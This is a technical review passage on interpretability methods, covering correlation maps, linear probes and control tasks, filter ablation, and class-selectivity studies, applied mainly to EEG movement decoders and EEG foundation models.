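$R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the prediction accounts for. When the filters are uncorrelated, it equals the sum of their squared correlations with the feature, which is 1 in both layers. The table also includes a layer of 100 identical filters.

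| Layer of 100 filters | Mean absolute correlation | Largest correlation | $R^2$ of the read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter carries the feature | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Each filter carries an equal part | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| All filters are copies with a correlation of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A correlation map looks the same for the last two layers, although one determines alpha power completely and the other hardly at all. Averaging squared correlations instead of absolute ones gives 0.01 in every row, which removes the false difference between the first two layers but still does not reveal the copies.

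If a block's $K$ filters are uncorrelated with one another, their mean absolute correlation with a feature cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{K}$. This limit is 0.20 for the 25 filters in block 1 of the deep network and 0.07 for the 200 filters in block 4. Block 4 can exceed its limit only if its filters correlate with one another. If the mean rises with depth, part of the rise may therefore come from filters becoming more alike, for instance because they all follow the movement class. Subtracting an untrained network's map does not rule this out, since training can change how strongly the filters correlate with one another.

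### Band power in movement decoders

In *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal*, Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli computed single-filter correlations and read-outs for the same networks. They trained the shallow network from 2017 and a larger one that adds a transformer. Each had one version that convolves along time and then across electrodes, and another that does both in a single step. All versions had 40 filters. The features were the power in five bands between 8 and 32 Hz, measured over a whole trial. The recordings came from two groups of nine people who imagined movements. One group was recorded with 22 electrodes and had four classes, and the other was recorded with three electrodes and had two classes.

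The read-outs from the 22-electrode networks reached an $R^2$ near 0.8 for some combinations of electrode and band, but the correlations between single filters and band power centred on zero. Their standard deviations were 0.16–0.20 with 22 electrodes and 0.24–0.27 with three. If the correlations were normally distributed, maps of their mean absolute values would show about 0.13–0.16 and 0.19–0.22. A reader of such maps might underestimate how closely the 22-electrode networks follow band power.

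The two measures rank the datasets differently. The three-electrode recordings produced higher single-filter correlations but generally lower $R^2$. Dixen and colleagues attribute the lower $R^2$ to that dataset having many more channels, but they say it has three both when describing the data and when discussing the single-filter correlations.

Overlap between filters may explain the reversal better. If the filters were uncorrelated, their squared correlations with a feature could not add up to more than 1. Over 40 filters, the sum is about 1.0–1.6 with 22 electrodes and 2.3–2.9 with three. With only three electrodes, the filters seem to repeat one another more, so combining them adds less.

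Neither the read-outs nor accuracy differed systematically between the one-step and two-step versions. Dixen and colleagues then compared the internal geometry of the networks by measuring how far apart their outputs were for the same trials. With 22 electrodes, the one-step and two-step versions were far apart, farther than networks of the same design trained on different parts of the data. Dixen and colleagues conclude that the versions hold the same information in different arrangements.

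Some of this distance may be trivial. Two networks with identical filters numbered differently would look dissimilar if their outputs were compared directly. Representational similarity analysis, the technique the paper names, normally avoids this by computing the distances between trials within each network and comparing those. Still, the matching read-outs are a good reason not to conclude that two networks have learned different things because their correlation maps differ.

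Dixen and colleagues also conclude that their networks learned spectral features. But they report no untrained baseline, and random filters followed by pooling can also pass on band power. They also combined trials from all nine subjects. People differ in the strength of their alpha rhythm, so unless the preprocessing removed these differences, a read-out could score well partly by identifying the subject.

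A read-out needs held-out trials even more than a correlation does, because it fits one weight per filter. If $K$ filters are unrelated to the feature, the expected $R^2$ on the data used for fitting is still about $K/(n-1)$ for $n$ independent samples. This expected $R^2$ is 0.001 for block 1 and 0.46 for block 4, using the effective sample sizes calculated earlier for one subject's 160 test trials. If the read-out were fitted and scored on the same trials, $R^2$ would therefore increase greatly with depth even in pure noise. Holding out whole trials solves this, provided that slow drift does not link them to the trials used for fitting.

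### Spectral features in EEG foundation models

Band power in a raw EEG recording comes from a background that falls smoothly with frequency, roughly as a power of $1/f$, and from rhythms such as alpha, which form peaks on top of it. If the background contributes 4 units of power in the alpha band and the rhythm contributes 6, doubling the background alone raises alpha power from 10 to 14. A filter that follows the overall strength of the signal will therefore correlate with "alpha power" without responding to the rhythm in particular. The 2017 maps use total band power, so they do not separate the rhythm from the background.

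Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *BrainCodes*, separated the background of each spectrum from its rhythms. They fitted a straight line to the spectrum on logarithmic axes, then used the line's slope to measure the background and the power above or below the line to measure the strength of the rhythms. They used linear regression to read both measures out of several EEG foundation models. Centring the values for each electrode prevented the regression from scoring well merely by distinguishing the electrodes.

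Their own model, BrainCodes, is small, with 1.9 million trainable parameters. It receives the EEG as codes from another network, BioCodec, and learns to fill in missing codes. For rhythms, the average $R^2$ over five bands rose from 0.270 in the BioCodec input to 0.340 in BrainCodes. The alpha band gained the most (0.160), followed by delta (0.096) and theta (0.075). The values for beta, gamma and the background slope did not change significantly. The input already contained much of the information, so the gain over the input is a better measure of what BrainCodes added than the final score alone.

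Alpha was by far the easiest rhythm to read out of BrainCodes, with an $R^2$ of 0.720. The other four bands must average only about 0.25. Two larger models, REVE and LaBraM, scored slightly lower on alpha (0.706 and 0.645) but higher on average across all five bands (0.397 and 0.361).

Avramidis and colleagues also tested the models with added rhythms, much as in their study of spectral grounding. At the strongest setting, a linear classifier identified which of four rhythms a model had received with 95% accuracy for BrainCodes and 88% for REVE. BrainCodes had an advantage in this test because it had been trained to identify the frequency of added rhythms. Reading out natural rhythms is a fairer test, and there BrainCodes has only a small lead, limited to alpha.

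Other studies from 2026 found less rhythmic information. *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026) reports that Kommineni and colleagues could read the background, but not the rhythms, out of models trained to reconstruct missing EEG. They attributed this to the training objective, since the background makes up most of the power that a model has to reconstruct. REVE also learned by reconstruction, so its alpha score of 0.706 does not fit this explanation well. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers summarise a model's outputs. The same paper cites evidence that averaging the outputs before the read-out can hide information that they contain individually.

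A model's decisions may not depend on the background even when the background can be read out from the model. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) tested for this dependence by flattening the background in the input. Performance at detecting abnormal clinical recordings fell by 0.110 for the foundation model BIOT and by 0.075 for LaBraM.

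### Readable but unused

Like a correlation map, a linear read-out misses power that two filters encode only jointly, as $A\cos\theta$ and $A\sin\theta$. A more flexible read-out could square the outputs first. But a read-out that can square and average would also recover band power perfectly from the raw EEG, so its success would not show that the network had computed band power.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained read-outs, called probes in this literature, to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's outputs. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained the same read-outs to predict these tags, which can only be learned by memorising them word by word.

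| Read-out | Correct on real tags | Correct on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four read-outs do equally well on the real tags, but the large neural network does almost as well on the random ones, so its score is poor evidence about the language model. Comparing real and random tags can also change which layer looks best. A linear read-out was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the difference in accuracy between real and random tags was larger for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

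For EEG, an analyst could assign each subject a random number and try to predict that number from the network's outputs on new trials. If this works, the read-out can recognise the subjects, and it could then use their identities to predict any stable differences in their alpha power. This is a real risk with foundation models. *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* notes that researchers have found it easy to decode a subject's identity from them.

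Control tasks remain common, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for read-outs. But a high score on random tags can come from the layer as well as from the read-out. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a read-out that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a language model's outputs identify the words, which is most of the information needed to look up a random tag.

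The best score from reading out every layer is partly luck, so *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) adds a control for choosing the layer. It also compares the models with classifiers that use band power directly, on the same data split.

A read-out can recover a feature accurately even when that feature does not help with the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A read-out still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1% and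 63.8%, still above chance.

They also built a task with strings of letters in which only the first letter mattered, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a read-out from the networks detected it well above chance. Detection was worse in smaller networks, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information through. A similar test for movement decoding would be to rescale the training recordings so that alpha power is the same in every trial, train a network on them, and then read alpha power out of its responses to normal recordings. If this works as well as it does for an ordinary network, the read-out is no evidence that the ordinary network needs alpha.

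Foundation models carry so many features that being able to read one out hardly distinguishes it from the others. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested 63 features that EEG researchers commonly compute by hand. Across all combinations of feature, dataset and model, 847 of 945 read-outs met the paper's criterion, and every feature met it at least once.

One way to test whether later layers need a feature is to delete it from a layer and run the rest of the network. Researchers often delete only the direction that the read-out found, which is one particular weighted sum of filters. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* why this fails. Suppose that two filters both output the feature $y$, and the read-out happens to use the first. Setting the first filter to zero makes that read-out fail, but a new one recovers $y$ from the second filter. Performance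 collapses if the next layer uses the first filter and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs $y$, because the layer still outputs it.

Jiang found this in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the deletion, a refitted read-out regained its original accuracy in every case checked, for example 0.988 compared with 0.987 before. The remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear read-out beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random directions. Deleting the information did the most damage several blocks before the layers where it was easiest to read.

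In a movement decoder, the analyst should also subtract the class averages from alpha power and from the layer's outputs before fitting the read-out. Otherwise, the test could delete information that the network uses but that is only correlated with alpha. For example, if a layer outputs only the class label, computed from gamma power, and alpha power correlates with the class at 0.5, a read-out predicts alpha from this output with an $R^2$ of 0.25. Deleting everything that predicts alpha would then delete the label and reduce the network's accuracy to chance, although the network never used alpha. With the class averages subtracted, the read-out could not predict alpha from this output, so nothing would be deleted.

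### Do class-selective filters matter?

Similar questions arise when the feature is the class itself. Many image-recognition networks contain filters that respond mainly to one class, and researchers have long treated such filters as clues to how a network works. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether these filters are especially important. Borrowing from neuroscience, they defined class selectivity as

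$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a filter's mean output for its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean output for all the others. If a filter averages 6 for the right hand, 2 for the left hand, 1 for the feet and 3 for rest, the mean for the other three classes is 2 and the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A filter that responds to one class only has an index of 1, and one that responds equally to all has an index of 0.

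A filter with a low index can still carry a lot of information. A filter with steady outputs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four movements identifies every class, but its index is only 0.33. Adding a constant to all outputs also changes the index. In the first example, adding 10 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.14. Finally, the index requires outputs that are never negative, as after ReLU. After ELU, means of 0.5 and −0.4 would give an index of 9. Class correlations are therefore the safer measure for the 2017 networks.

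Morcos and colleagues removed filters one at a time by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the drop in the network's test performance. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, a filter's selectivity was almost unrelated to the drop, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective filters tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. The researchers concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a filter's importance.

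They also found that batch normalisation made filters less class-selective but increased the class information in each one, measured as mutual information. The 2017 deep EEG network also uses batch normalisation, so its filters could carry plenty of class information even if their correlations with class are modest.

Later in 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of the damage caused by removing a filter. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

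Zhou and colleagues removed filters from the last convolutional layer one at a time, and more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will always look large to some extent, so they repeated the test with random combinations of filters, and removing these did less damage to individual classes. A filter's selectivity also predicted its largest effect on any one class well, though it still predicted overall damage poorly.

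The two results are compatible, since a filter can matter greatly to a few classes and have little effect on average accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) likewise describes them as using different measures of importance. The distinction matters less for a movement decoder, where losing 23 points of accuracy in one of four equally common classes would lower overall accuracy by almost 6 points.

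### When other filters can take over

Removing one filter at a time can be misleading even for a single class. Suppose that two filters each output 8 during rest and 1 during movement, and that the network classifies a trial as rest if their sum exceeds 7. The sum is 16 during rest and 2 during movement. Removing either filter leaves 8 and 1, so every decision stays correct. Removing both leaves 0 in every trial, so the network never detects rest. Testing the filters one at a time would therefore suggest that neither is needed, although the decision depends entirely on these two filters.

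Removing groups of filters can reveal such duplication. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed, one after another, the filters whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference. The random groups are a weak comparison because they were not chosen for their effect on the class, but the rapid losses show that a small group can matter more than the effects of removing its members individually would suggest. In another study from 2018, Amjad and colleagues confirmed that single selective filters are dispensable, but when they removed many filters in succession, they found signs that selectivity helps.

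Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raised a more basic objection. Removal tests a network that has already learned to work with the filter, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective filters in the first place. They changed the training objective instead:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the filters, excluding the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

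In ResNet20, a network for small photographs, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Reducing it about 20-fold, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points. In ResNet18, trained on a harder set of images, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced it from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy in this network, to about 25% at the strongest setting.

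The penalty might move selectivity from single filters to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. This exception makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes. A network could also lower the index by adding a constant to its outputs, so Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using a measure that ignores such shifts. The penalised networks still differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the penalty must have changed more than the offset.

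These results show that image classifiers can work well without highly selective filters, but networks that have such filters may still rely on them. The results therefore do not contradict the bed example. If a normally trained network has one filter for beds, it can depend on that filter to recognize bedrooms, even though another network could have spread the same information over fifty filters.

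Why networks develop selective filters at all remained unclear. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for the answer early in training (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). They followed the 50-layer ResNet-50 through 90 passes over its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

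Applying the penalty strongly to the early and middle layers from the start lowered the network's final accuracy, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass or later. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted an early penalty after a few passes, the network took more than 20 further passes to recover. Rewarding selectivity in the early phase did not help.

They interpret the selective filters in the early and middle layers of a trained network as left over from an earlier phase when they were useful. During that phase, the outputs of early and late layers were much more alike than they were afterwards, so the late layers may have relied directly on crude class signals from the early ones. The experiment supports the idea that timing matters, but the mechanism is still speculative. A strong penalty on a network that has barely begun to learn could disrupt it in other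 ways, and a mild penalty from the start made little difference.

In their removal tests, removing the most selective filters from the early and middle layers did less damage throughout training than removing random ones, but in the last layers it did more. Strong class correlations are therefore better evidence that filters matter when they appear in the last layers than when they appear in the middle.

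*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) supports the class-specific view. It identified 26 units in a general-purpose audio model that responded to both classical music and jazz. Removing these units affected recognition of musical genres, while removing random units had no effect. On a second dataset, removing random units had some effect, but it was smaller and scattered over the classes.

Existing techniques are enough to apply this to the 2017 deep network. An analyst could rank the filters of a block by how strongly they correlate with alpha power within each class, remove the top 5, 10 and 20 together, and record the accuracy for each movement. Removing random groups of the same sizes would show how much accuracy drops when any filters are lost. Replacing the outputs with those from another trial is better than setting them to zero, because zero is an ordinary value after ELU and does not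 mean that a filter is inactive. If removing even the largest group has no more effect than removing a random one, the analyst should refit the linear read-out before concluding that the network can do without alpha, since the remaining filters may still encode it.
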